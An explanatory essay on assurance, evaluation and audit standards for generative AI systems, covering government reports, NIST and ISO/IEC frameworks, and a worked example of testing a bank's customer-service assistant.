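# Assurance, evaluation and accountability standards for generative AI systems

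## What assurance is, and why generative AI makes it hard

Assurance is the work of gathering evidence about something, judging that evidence against stated criteria, and telling other people how much confidence it justifies. Accountants do this for company accounts, and laboratories and inspectors do it for electrical goods, buildings and meat. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) adopts the British government's definition of AI assurance as the process of measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems.

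A generative AI system produces text, images, code or actions. It is built around a model, which is a network that a developer has trained on large amounts of data. The system includes the model, its written instructions, its tools, the filters on its inputs and outputs, and the user interface. The same model can be used in thousands of systems, and a finding about the model may not hold for a particular system. The company that puts a system to use is called the deployer.

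Suppose a bank adds a customer-service assistant to its phone app. As is common, it rents the model from a developer. Its own staff write the instructions, connect the assistant to the price list and to customers' balances, give it a tool for freezing lost cards, and add a filter to block investment advice. The developer knows how it trained the model but has never seen the price list, and the bank's staff, who know its customers, have never seen the training data.

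### The terms

Evaluation is the broadest term. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline from the US government's standards institute, treats it as any documented determination of whether, or how far, something meets a set of criteria. Testing is one method of evaluation, in which someone follows a fixed, repeatable procedure and measures the result. The bank would be testing the assistant if it asked it 500 questions about fees and counted the correct answers. Interviewing 20 customers about whether the answers helped would be evaluation but not testing.

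Evaluation includes verification, which checks a system against its specification, and validation, which checks that it serves its intended use. If the specification requires the bank's assistant to quote fees from the current price list, the bank can verify that it does. But the assistant fails validation if most customers open it because they have just noticed a fraudulent payment and it can only quote fees. NIST points out that validation requires knowledge of the user and the setting, while verification does not. The developer can therefore verify its model but lacks the knowledge to validate the bank's assistant.

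Verification and validation have other meanings in ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that two international standards organisations publish for testing and certification. There, verification confirms that a claim about the past is true, and validation confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible. For example, an assessor would verify the claim that the assistant answered 96% of October's fee questions correctly, and validate the claim that it will handle the new mortgages.

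ISO/IEC define an audit as obtaining relevant information and evaluating it objectively to determine how far an object fulfils specified requirements, and they add that someone must define those requirements before the audit starts. Researchers who test the assistant without set requirements, to see what they find, are evaluating it. Someone who checks whether the bank reviewed every change to the instructions, as bank policy demands, is auditing the bank's conduct more than its software.

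Assurance uses audits and other kinds of evidence, and also involves telling someone else what the evidence supports. People sometimes confuse assurance with auditing. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners and experts, some of whom used "audit" as shorthand with clients. Several with experience in fields such as financial services objected to using the word loosely because it has a specific regulatory meaning.

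In certification, a third party states that an object meets the requirements, whereas an audit can end in a bad report. When a supplier makes the same statement about its own product, ISO/IEC call it a declaration. The object of a certificate can be a product, a process, an organisation or a person, and these are often confused. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) discusses certifying assurance professionals and the processes they use, but leaves the certification of AI products out of scope. An auditor's professional certificate is evidence about the auditor, not about the bank's assistant.

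One level up, an accreditation body attests that a certifier or laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) explains that this is the last level, and that accreditation bodies declare their own compliance with the standard for accreditors. Peer assessment by similar bodies gives some further confidence.

This vocabulary is not settled for AI. When NIST released its draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* in August 2026, it was still asking the public how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

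### First, second and third parties

ISO/IEC defines these labels by the assessor's relationship to the object being assessed. The first party provides the object, the second has an interest in using it, and the third is independent of the provider and has no interest in using it. A consultant who works under the provider's control still counts as a first party. Examples of second parties include regulators who enforce consumer-protection law, since they represent users.

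The bank is a second party when it tries out the developer's model before buying, and a first party when it tests the assistant it is about to offer customers, because it is the provider of that assistant. An independent laboratory with no plan to use either product would be a third party to both.

In their glossary, Groves and colleagues instead define a second party as an assessor with a contractual relationship to the assessed company, and a third party as a reviewer without one. A financial auditor hired and paid by the client would be a second party under this definition but a third party under ISO/IEC's. They concede that the distinction is often unclear in practice. Readers therefore learn little from a claim of "third-party assessment" unless they also know who paid for the work and who controlled it.

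Third-party assessment is not always worth its cost. According to Carnahan and Phelps, a supplier's own declaration is the usual choice where failure would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls can deal with bad products.

### Five links, and what financial audit shows about them

Assurance is a chain of criteria, evidence, judgement, report and consequence. Someone states what the system should do. Someone gathers evidence of what it does, judges that evidence against the criteria, and reports the conclusion to the people who will rely on it. The conclusion then has consequences for an identifiable party. Merkel's (2021) NIST slides, *Self Declaration and Attestation*, reduce the technical part to four questions: how should it perform, how do we know, who says so, and what about next week?

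The fifth link mostly comes from outside the technical process. A certifier can suspend or withdraw its certificate, but ISO/IEC note that a statement of conformity is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee. The rest of that link must come from a contract, a regulator, a court or customers who leave.

In financial audit, every link has failed at some point. The criteria are a financial reporting framework, the rules for what counts as revenue or debt. According to *The five elements*, a guide from the accountants' institute ICAEW, suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Practitioners without suitable criteria have nothing to audit against, and the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB, 2021) tells them to find better criteria, narrow the work to the part the criteria suit, or do a different job, such as consulting, without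 calling it assurance.

Auditors also need enough evidence of the right kind, and the IAASB does not accept a shortage as a reason to switch partway through from a stronger form of assurance to a weaker one. Without that evidence, auditors can miss imaginary profits, as ZZZZ Best's accountants did. The company was once worth $220 million on the stock market, but its assets were sold off for $62,000. A board member of the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, described the case in the 2010 *Remarks to the Council of Institutional Investors Informal Accounting and Auditing Group*.

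Sometimes auditors had the evidence but their judgement failed. In the 1980s US agencies alleged that accounting firms had given savings and loan institutions clean opinions despite knowing of their problems, and three large firms paid hundreds of millions of dollars to settle. Financial incentives may help explain this. According to the PCAOB speech, auditing fell from 70% of the major firms' revenue in 1977 to 30% in 2000, with consulting and other services, often for the same clients, making up the difference.

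Outsiders learn the auditor's judgement from the report, and its wording depends on the level of assurance. Under "reasonable assurance", the auditor gives an opinion on the accounts. Under "limited assurance", the auditor has done less work and states only whether anything came to light to suggest a material error. Neither level is a guarantee. Assurance levels for AI audits borrow this idea of grades. If no report reaches outsiders, only the company may have learned something from the audit. Even a published report shows investors little of the work behind it, and the IAASB admits that they often cannot judge an audit's quality for themselves.

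That is why the last link matters. Until 2002 American audit firms reviewed one another. Lawsuits sometimes followed a collapse, but no outside body routinely inspected the work. Between 1997 and 2002 more than 800 companies, about one in ten, had to restate their results because of accounting irregularities. After Enron collapsed, the Department of Justice indicted its auditor, Arthur Andersen, for shredding documents, and a jury convicted the firm, as the SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors* recounts. (The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.) In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), with inspectors and the power to fine audit firms or revoke their registration.

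Restatements fell from 1,795 in 2006 to 674 in 2009, and the PCAOB speaker credits the reform. The figures are consistent with that claim but don't prove it. The speaker had an interest in defending the institution, and restatements peaked four years after the law, perhaps because stricter audits were uncovering old errors.

### Where generative systems strain the chain

Open-ended output is hard to assess against criteria. An auditor can check a balance sheet against accounting rules, but there are many acceptable replies to a customer who types "card gone, I'm in Lisbon, help". A reply can also be accurate and polite but useless because it puts the emergency number last. NIST gives the example of a test that counts how many inputs from a fixed dataset get the standard response, but much of what the bank cares about has no standard response. NIST concedes that some objectives are hard to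 turn into testable criteria at all.

Variation between runs makes test results less conclusive. Generative models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. If a customer service assistant misquotes a fee one time in a hundred, a tester who asks about it 100 times still has about a 37% chance of seeing no error (0.99¹⁰⁰). After 300 runs with no errors, the tester can conclude, at the usual 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 1%. At a 1% error rate, 10,000 customers would get a wrong answer in a million such conversations. These calculations also assume that the test questions resemble what customers really ask.

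Customers often use an AI assistant in ways that nobody planned, such as asking it to explain a tax letter or draft a complaint to a landlord. But validation depends on knowing how a system will be used. As a system becomes more complex, the number of situations an evaluator might want to test also grows much faster than the testing budget.

A company's accounts for last year don't change during the audit, but the assistant can change whenever the developer replaces the model, a bank employee edits the instructions or someone uploads a new price list. Any of these changes may make last month's report out of date. The remedy is to keep checking the assistant after release, but monitoring after release is the service that clients request least, according to *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, an account of a 2026 summit by Pratt, a staff member of the non-profit Partnership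 on AI.

Every step of assurance is harder when one firm develops the model and another deploys it. Each firm holds only part of the information an assessor needs, and the UK government found that companies may refuse to share theirs, either to protect commercial secrets or because they fear weakening their security. When the assistant misleads a customer, the fault may lie in the model, in the bank's instructions or in how the two interact, so each firm can blame the other.

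Uncertainty alone does not rule out assurance. Financial auditors also work from samples, and they promise reasonable assurance rather than certainty. To account for changing people and settings, NIST suggests adapting methods from psychology and other social sciences, with some loss of precision. The lack of agreed criteria and the division of information between parties seem to be harder problems, because a larger test would solve neither.

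### What each party needs to know

In the bank example, the people who rely on assurance want different things from it.

- The bank needs to know whether the assistant handles its own products and customers well enough to release. It also needs to know which version of the model the developer tested and with which safeguards switched on, how much warning it will get before the model changes, and who pays for mistakes.
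- Its customers need to know that they are talking to a machine, which answers they can act on, and whether it can do things to their accounts. When it gets something wrong, they need a person who can put it right.
- The regulator needs to know who at the bank answers for the assistant, whether the bank measures its errors and acts on them, and whether its records would let an investigator reconstruct a disputed conversation. It also has a question that no single bank can answer, namely how many other banks depend on the same model.

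A developer's report that its model gives little help to someone building a weapon may be excellent work but still leave almost everything on this list unanswered.

### What force a document has

Documents about AI assurance tend to look alike, with numbered clauses and plenty of "should". Their legal force differs enormously.

| Document | Who writes it | Its force | What can add to that force |
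|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory report | A government body, committee or research group | None | A legislature or regulator takes up its advice |
| Voluntary standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI | A standards organisation, by consensus | None unless a company agrees to it | A buyer puts it in a contract, or a law requires it |
| Harmonised standard | A European standards body, at the European Commission's request | Optional, but the law presumes that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers | The presumption begins once the EU's Official Journal lists the standard |
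| Statute | A legislature | Binds whoever falls within its terms | Regulators and courts enforce it |
| Company commitment | The company itself | Usually the company can rewrite it | A contract, a law against misleading statements, or a statute that holds the company to its word |

A text can move from one row to another. NIST plans to give its testing draft to the committee that represents the United States in international AI standards work, and expects to have no more say over it after that than any other contributor. If the draft becomes a standard, it will bind nobody until a party such as the bank writes it into a contract or a legislature writes it into law. Labels can also mislead. The IAASB publishes its assurance framework in the same handbook as its auditing standards, but the framework sets no requirements, and an auditor may not claim to have worked "in accordance with" it.

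## How government advisers framed the problem

Four official reports from 2024 and 2025 set out what AI assurance needs, but they differ on what is missing. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications and internet policy, published the *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) in March 2024. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit set up by Singapore's technology and media regulator, published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) later that year. The governor of California asked a group of academics for advice, and they wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The UK government published its roadmap for third-party assurance in September 2025.

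| Source | What it finds missing | What it wants from government |
|---|---|---|
| NTIA | Independent evaluation, agreed standards for it, and consequences | Guidance, money for tools and people, and compulsory evaluation of some high-risk systems |
| AI Verify Foundation | A clear split of responsibility between the firms behind a system | Encouragement to agree the split in advance, and laws flexible enough for the cases it misses |
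| Bommasani and colleagues | Information that developers hold and outsiders lack | Disclosure rules, protection for outside testers and whistleblowers, and incident reporting |
| UK government | Assurance providers of known quality | Help in building a profession and a market |

### NTIA: evaluation needs information and consequences

NTIA asked the public how to hold AI companies to account. It received more than 1,440 comments, about 1,250 of them from individuals writing for themselves. Goodman, the principal author of NTIA's report, organized the answers into a sequence in which companies document their systems, disclose information and give outsiders access. Independent evaluators then use this information and access to test and audit the systems, and their findings lead to liability, regulatory action or lost business.

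An evaluator in this scheme can check whether a company's claims about its system are true, or whether the system meets a baseline for trustworthiness. The first check is easier because the company has supplied the criteria, but a company can pass it by claiming very little. If the bank promised only that its assistant replies within five seconds, an auditor could honestly confirm this while the assistant kept giving customers the wrong fees.

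The report makes eight recommendations to the federal government, under three headings.

- **Guidance.** Agencies should help write guidelines for AI audits and auditors, improve standard disclosures (perhaps with something like a nutrition label), and advise on how liability rules apply to AI.
- **Support.** They should invest in people and tools, such as test datasets, computing power and prizes for red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. They should also fund research on evaluation.
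- **Requirements.** They should require independent evaluation of high-risk systems "as needed", build central capacity to deal with AI risks across sectors, and make government contractors and grantees adopt sound assurance practices. The central capacity could include registries of high-risk uses, incidents and audits.

The words "as needed" are an important qualification. Goodman recommends compulsory evaluation only "in some circumstances", depending on how and where people use the system. In its fact sheet, NTIA (2024) dropped these qualifications and simply told agencies to require audits and inspections of high-risk systems. This makes NTIA's support for mandates look firmer than it is in the report.

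NTIA's *Role of Standards* (2024), a chapter of the report, also calls the shortage of consensus technical standards a barrier to assurance, perhaps more so for general-purpose models. Without these standards, companies can't tell what they should comply with, and two auditors can measure the same system against different benchmarks. An international standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication, and developers replace their models several times in that period. Cost is a smaller obstacle, but the standards that commenters cited would have cost more than $1,700 to buy, which matters to charities and members of the public who want a say.

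Standards bodies hesitate to decide questions of values, so a standard may specify how to measure a risk without setting an acceptable level. For instance, it could specify how the bank should count misquoted fees but not whether one in a hundred is acceptable. NTIA concludes that complying with such a standard does not show that a company has managed its risks acceptably, and that setting limits requires law or regulation.

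The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI addressed the same shortage in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). It proposed an exchange in which standards organisations, companies, scientists and civil society groups would keep a register of standards for measuring and evaluating AI systems, and identify gaps. The register would help people find and compare standards, though the exchange would have no power to set limits either.

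Goodman counted on NIST to supply some of the missing audit guidance under Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

### Singapore: agree who is responsible in advance

AI Verify Foundation wants developers and deployers to agree in advance, as far as possible, on who is responsible for what, so that they do not blame each other later. Each firm would be responsible for what it controls, as in cloud computing, where the provider looks after the underlying infrastructure and the customer looks after whatever it builds on top. In the bank's case, the developer would be responsible for how it trained the model, and the bank for the instructions, the price list and the tool that freezes cards.

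The division of responsibility would depend on the type of model. If the bank downloaded an open-weight model and ran it on its own computers, it would have more control and therefore more responsibility. The Foundation would at least expect it to use a reputable download site, to lower the risk of getting a copy that someone had tampered with. The Foundation wants developers to lead the work of dividing responsibility because they know their models best. Developers also have an interest in how responsibility is divided, which is a reason to include deployers in that work.

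It is hard to assign responsibility based on who controls what when a failure comes from the way two parts interact. The Foundation accepts that no advance agreement will cover every case, so it suggests several safety nets. Developers could cover customers' losses, as some, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had already begun to do for certain customers facing copyright claims. Governments could make it easier for users to prove that an AI product harmed them. For remaining cases, the Foundation suggests studying no-fault insurance, which pays regardless of who was to blame and which some US states use for car accidents. Customers would get money sooner, but unless premiums rose after failures, the firms involved would have little reason to prevent more.

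The Foundation treats third-party testing as a complement to companies' own testing, as in finance and healthcare, and calls for common standards so that results are comparable. Singapore has since run a pilot that pairs testers with companies deploying generative AI. The Foundation also wants companies to set up systems to monitor and report incidents, because even careful development leaves faults, and prompt reporting lets someone fix them. The testing, the standards and the incident reporting are all voluntary.

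### California: trust, but verify

California's report came after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required third-party audits of frontier models and a way to shut them down, and made developers liable for catastrophic harm. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, Newsom shared the goal of preventing catastrophes but thought the bill was too sweeping and poorly matched to the pace of the technology. After the veto, he asked three senior academics and policy experts for advice.

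Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote the resulting report, take no position on any bill. Their main complaint is that outsiders know too little. They cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on what they made public. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for what developers did to reduce those risks, and 15% for the effects of their models in use.

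The "trust" in "trust but verify" reflects the fact that developers understand their technology better than anyone else. The report recommends that they publicly explain their safety practices, security and testing. Companies already have much of this information, so publishing it should be little extra burden. But developers can disclose only what they know, and they may present it selectively. The report cites the tobacco industry as a warning, because it distorted public understanding despite the available evidence.

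Verification would come partly from outside researchers, who number in the thousands, have more varied backgrounds than any company's staff, and don't depend on the developer for money. The obstacle is often legal, because companies' terms of service can forbid safety testing, and researchers who find flaws risk losing their accounts or being sued. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for good-faith testing, similar to the protection given to people who look for security flaws in software. The advisers endorse the idea.

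Like Groves and colleagues, the paper counts a paid outside tester as a second party, so an ordinary commercial auditor would not be independent in the sense it describes. It asks developers to disclose whether they paid an evaluator, how much time and access the evaluator had, and any limits on what the evaluator could publish.

Employees can also provide evidence, but many whistleblower laws protect only people who report a breach of the law. An employee who reports that a company broke its own safety policy by releasing a model may therefore have no protection. The authors suggest that legislators consider covering such cases.

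Testing before release cannot catch every problem, so the report also recommends a system for reporting harm afterwards. The proposal builds on a recommendation for adverse event reporting from the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts that advised the US president. Government would decide which events count, what a report must contain, who has to file one and who sees it. Regulators would not need to predict every kind of harm. Similar systems already exist for aviation, vaccines and vehicle defects. NASA, for example, collects confidential reports of aviation incidents, which encourages people to report when they might otherwise fear blame. Opening a system to the public brings in more reports, but someone must then work out which are reliable.

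California has since put several of these ideas into law. SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, requires frontier developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents, and it protects some whistleblowers. Its requirements on outside testing are weaker. According to *California's SB 53*, a guide from the Future of Privacy Forum, developers must disclose the role of any third-party evaluators but do not have to use them. SB 53 does not include the safe harbour for researchers.

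SB 813, which Newsom signed in September 2026, creates a voluntary scheme for independent assessors and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its sponsor says in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, 2026) that the law codifies one of the panel's primary recommendations. The law matches the panel's advice only loosely, since the panel recommended third-party assessment but its most concrete proposal was to protect independent researchers, whereas SB 813 sets up a class of approved organisations.

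Several contributors to the 2025 report wrote about the subject again in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). They regard SB 53 as a critical first step and note that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. They also think California needs a stronger supply of evaluators and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Because they helped design the approach, they are not neutral, and their concerns about what it still needs are more informative than their praise.

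### The United Kingdom: build a profession first

The UK government treats assurance as both a safeguard and an industry that could grow. Its roadmap lists four barriers to a trusted third-party assurance market.

- **Quality.** Buyers can't easily tell good providers from bad. Certificates in AI assurance exist, but no organisation with accreditation from UKAS, the national accreditation service, issues them. The roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum finding that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.
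- **Skills.** An assessor may need to know machine learning, law and governance, and no clear training route covers the combination. Firms mostly train their own auditors.
- **Access to information.** Some work requires only documents, while other work requires access to a model's inner workings. Clients and assessors have no shared expectations about which is appropriate.
- **Innovation.** Assessors need new methods for new capabilities, but they see little of how developers build their systems, and the market gives them weak incentives to invest.

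The government considered three ways of improving quality and chose to start by certifying or registering professionals, though it thought creating a regulated profession immediately might be premature.

The roadmap postponed certifying the processes that assessors use. It cites the Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying the security of computer products, where approval took six months to a year on average and the cost deterred many firms. AI assessors also tailor their work to each client, so there may be no single process to certify. Most seriously, a certificate could suggest agreement about methods where none exists and discourage firms from changing them as knowledge improves.

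The government also judged it too early to rely on accrediting assurance firms, because there are few standards to accredit them against. UKAS is developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. That standard concerns how a company manages AI, so a certificate would be weak evidence that the bank's assistant quotes the right fees.

The roadmap reports that the UK's AI assurance market has more than 524 firms, which generated about £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024 (roughly, the value of their output minus what they bought in to produce it). The consultancy Frontier Economics produced the first estimate, according to its page *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market*. Most of the firms also do other work. *What is AI assurance*, from BCS, the UK's chartered institute for IT, reports that only 84 of them specialise in AI assurance,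 and that these account for about £360 million. The government says that third-party providers, the subject of the roadmap, are a relatively small part of the market.

The forecasts are even less reliable. In November 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology forecast in *Assuring a responsible future for AI* that the market could exceed £6.53 billion by 2035. Ten months later the roadmap put the figure at £18.8 billion. Both start from £1.01 billion and differ only in assumed growth, which is about 18% a year in the first forecast and 30% in the second. Both also depend on removing barriers, which makes them closer to ambitions than predictions.

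Progress since then has been modest. In June 2026, the government launched a consortium that is to do much of the work, as reported in Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). According to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, the consortium is to develop a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information assessors need. BCS leads the consortium, which has an initial term of one year and includes UKAS, the British Standards Institution and the Ada Lovelace Institute.

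In the roadmap, the government also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with applications opening in spring 2026. An entry in the OECD's policy database, *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), listed the fund as active that July but named no recipients. Keir Starmer's government published the roadmap but ended in 2026, so the next steps are up to its successor.

### Grow the market or require its use?

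The UK approach assumes that organisations will buy good assurance once they can find it, and the roadmap does not list a lack of demand among its four barriers. The government was less confident in 2024, when, according to IST's *UK government report highlights opportunities in AI assurance*, the department identified limited demand as one of the barriers.

Supporters of a market-led approach can point to NTIA's finding about standards, because audits required by law would mean little without agreed criteria. Goodman cites environmental and social certification as a warning, since vague criteria there risk turning certificates into "cheap talk". A mandate would also make many companies seek audits at once, when few people can assess advanced models, so weak assessors would get work along with good ones.

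Responding to NTIA in ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation argued that voluntary frameworks adapt faster and that businesses should hire AI engineers instead of more auditors and lawyers. techUK's *DSIT’s AI assurance roadmap takes its next step* describes signs of voluntary demand, with investors asking for assurance evidence, insurers considering it when they decide on cover, and buyers starting to put AI governance into contracts. techUK is an industry body with a role in the consortium, so it has reason to be optimistic.

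Relying on buyers is a problem because they are often not the people at risk. A bank has some reason to pay for testing, since a bad assistant would lose it customers. But if a frontier model helps a criminal attack a hospital's computers, the victims may never have bought anything from the developer, and the developer's customers have little reason to pay for tests against that danger. Companies with the most to hide can also stay out of a voluntary scheme, and an assessor who depends on a client's cooperation must accept whatever access the client offers.

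Enforcement is another reason to mandate third-party verification. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that without such a mandate, regulators may enforce SB 53 only in egregious cases. That seems right for any law that relies on companies' descriptions of themselves. A regulator can see when a company hasn't published its safety framework, but it is much harder to see when a company has published one and ignored it.

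Past mandates give some support to each side. After the 1929 crash, the US began requiring public companies to have audits, which created steady work for the auditing profession, but Congress didn't create the PCAOB to supervise those auditors until nearly 70 years later. Seat belts are a more encouraging precedent. Bommasani and colleagues recount that the US government required them in new cars in 1968, nine years after Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt, despite the car industry's opposition. But seat belts have been shown to work, and there is much less evidence that AI audits prevent harm.

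Both camps want standards, trained assessors and access to information, but they disagree about whether these will develop before a law creates demand for them. A legislature can act before this is settled by requiring developers to give qualified evaluators access, disclose who tested a model and on what terms, and report incidents, because these duties don't depend on mature standards. For frontier models, where outsiders bear much of the risk, this seems a better first step than waiting for buyers to demand assurance or requiring an auditor's certificate of safety. The case for a new mandate is weaker for the bank's assistant, because the bank already has a regulator that can ask for evidence.

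Politicians have become more interested in making AI audits compulsory. LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory audits, while lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls. One AI governance specialist told CIO Dive, a trade publication, that California's voluntary scheme was a first step towards "more required or expected audits". In December 2026, before that scheme had taken effect, Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026) described a new state bill that would put outside auditors inside the largest developers.

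## Written standards: what they ask for and what they leave out

Standards for AI can govern an organisation's processes or a system's measured performance. A process standard might require a bank to test its AI assistant before each release and record who approved it. A performance standard might allow the assistant to get at most one in every 100 questions about fees wrong. The bank could meet the process standard with a poor assistant if someone tested it, recorded the bad results and still approved the release. A good assistant could meet the performance standard even if the bank had no procedures, but if the developer replaced the model a month later and nobody retested it, the assistant could fall short without the bank noticing.

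Other standards cover test methods, such as how to choose questions and count errors. They help people compare results but usually set no passing score. Most of the main AI standards concern processes or methods and leave the passing score to the company.

### NIST's framework and its profile for generative AI

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a process document for organisations of any size, in any industry. It divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation governs by deciding who is responsible for AI risks and what its policies are. It maps a system by working out its purpose, who will use it and whom it could harm. It measures those risks by testing for them and tracking them, and manages them by deciding which to deal with first and how. Governing covers all of the organisation's AI work, while staff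 can repeat the other three for each system.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), usually known as AI 600-1, applies the framework to generative AI and lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse.

| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
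| Confabulation | False content that a system presents confidently |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, and encouragement of self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks and unauthorised use of personal data |
| Environmental impacts | Damage from the computing that training and use require |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Worse results for some groups or languages, and outputs that are too alike |
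| Human-AI configuration | People trusting a system too much, avoiding it without good reason or growing attached to it |
| Information integrity | Cheaper and larger campaigns of false or misleading content |
| Information security | Easier hacking with AI's help, and attacks on AI systems themselves |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works and exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Synthetic child abuse material and intimate images of adults without their consent |
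| Value chain and component integration | Poorly vetted or untraceable data, models and software from suppliers |

Confabulation is the obvious risk for the bank's assistant, since a wrong fee looks just like a correct one. The last row also matters, because the bank rents its model from another company.

NIST included only risks for which it found evidence at the time, and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. Jessica Newman, who directed an AI security programme at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, complained in Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* that NIST had ignored requests from numerous groups for a category on work and the labour market.

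Most of the document consists of suggested actions, about 200 of them, which concentrate on four areas.

- Governance actions include keeping an inventory of AI systems and the model versions they use, planning how to halt a system that poses unacceptable risks, and protecting whistleblowers.
- Provenance means where a piece of content came from and how people or software have changed it. NIST suggests checking whether watermarks and similar markers work, and whether users understand what these tell them.
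- For testing before release, NIST advises comparing outputs with known correct answers and attacking the system to find weaknesses. It warns against drawing general conclusions from a few anecdotes. The people who run exercises such as red teaming should not be developers of the same model.
- Incident disclosure covers what a report of a failure should contain, who should receive it, and how the organisation should review its own response afterwards.

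NIST does not expect every organisation to take every action. Some make sense only for a developer, and others only for a deployer.

Both documents are voluntary, and their future is uncertain. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. In August 2026 NIST still described the revised framework as in progress. NIST's project web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, listed no version of AI 600-1 later than July 2024 when NIST announced plans there this year for another profile, on critical infrastructure. The White House named only the framework, but applying the same policy to AI 600-1 would affect a quarter of its risks, because it has separate categories for information integrity, environmental impacts and harmful bias.

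### One action, worked through for the bank

In governance action GV-1.3-002, AI 600-1 advises organisations to "establish minimum thresholds for performance or assurance criteria" and review them when deciding whether to release a system. Suppose the bank wants to do this for questions about fees.

The bank would start by writing a release policy that sets a limit, say 1% of fee answers wrong, and names someone with the power to refuse a release. It would also have to define a wrong answer. If a customer asks what it costs to withdraw cash abroad, and the assistant gives the flat charge but leaves out the percentage fee, the bank should probably count that as wrong. A clumsy sentence with the right numbers would pass. Freezing the wrong customer's card would need its own, much lower limit.

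The next step is testing, for which action MP-2.3-001 recommends comparing outputs with known correct answers, which here come from the price list. The bank could take 1,000 questions from real customer messages, remove the personal details, and put the questions to the complete assistant, with the same instructions and filters it will have when customers use it.

Suppose the assistant gets seven of 1,000 answers wrong. That is 0.7%, under the bank's 1% limit, but an assistant with a true error rate of 1% would do at least this well about 22% of the time. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, the bank can accept no more than four errors. But an assistant with a true error rate of only 0.5% would fail that test more than half the time. The bank has to choose a rule before it sees the results, and AI 600-1 does not specify one.

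Staff would then send the results to the person who approves releases, as MS-2.3-003 suggests, and file them under a retention policy (GV-1.5-003). The file should contain the questions, the answers, how staff marked them, the versions of the model, instructions and price list, the decision, and the reasons for any exception. With these records, the bank can repeat the test when the developer changes the model, and an investigator can find out whether the bank knew about a problem before a customer complained.

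The developer holds some of what the bank needs. AI 600-1 suggests contract clauses that let a buyer evaluate a supplier's processes, and advises buyers to ask for notice of serious incidents. A large bank may get these terms, but a small charity renting the same model probably won't.

A bank that did all this work would know much more about its assistant than one that didn't. But a bank that set its limit at 10% could follow the same action just as faithfully. Because the profile is voluntary, nobody has to check either bank's work.

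### What an ISO/IEC certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to control its AI work. A company can have an outsider check its processes against these requirements and certify them. The company first chooses what the certificate will cover, such as all its AI or just one department's. Its leaders adopt a policy and assign responsibilities. Staff assess the risks and the possible effects on people, and the company audits itself and corrects the problems it finds.

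An annex lists 38 controls, and the company must justify leaving any of them out. One control requires it to define how it will verify and validate its AI systems, and by what criteria. The bank's auditor could therefore ask to see the fee test, and object if the bank's own procedure required the test and nobody had run it. But the standard sets no error rate for the bank to meet.

The certifier normally reads the company's documents first and then checks whether staff follow them. It returns at least once a year, and the certificate lasts three years. The certificate applies to the management system, so a company that advertises an "ISO 42001-certified chatbot" is misdescribing its certification.

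ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for firms that certify management systems, including what their auditors must know. An accreditation body can use it to decide whether a certifier is competent. This makes certificates from different firms more comparable, though they still cover only management systems.

The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers AI testing. One part, a technical specification, explains how to apply established software-testing standards to AI. ISO and IEC use technical specifications when a subject is still developing. The wider programme includes work on red teaming and on systems that answer text prompts with text. NIST's AI 800-2, on benchmark evaluations, is also guidance on method. The bank could use documents like these to design a better fee test, but it would still have to choose the 1% figure itself.

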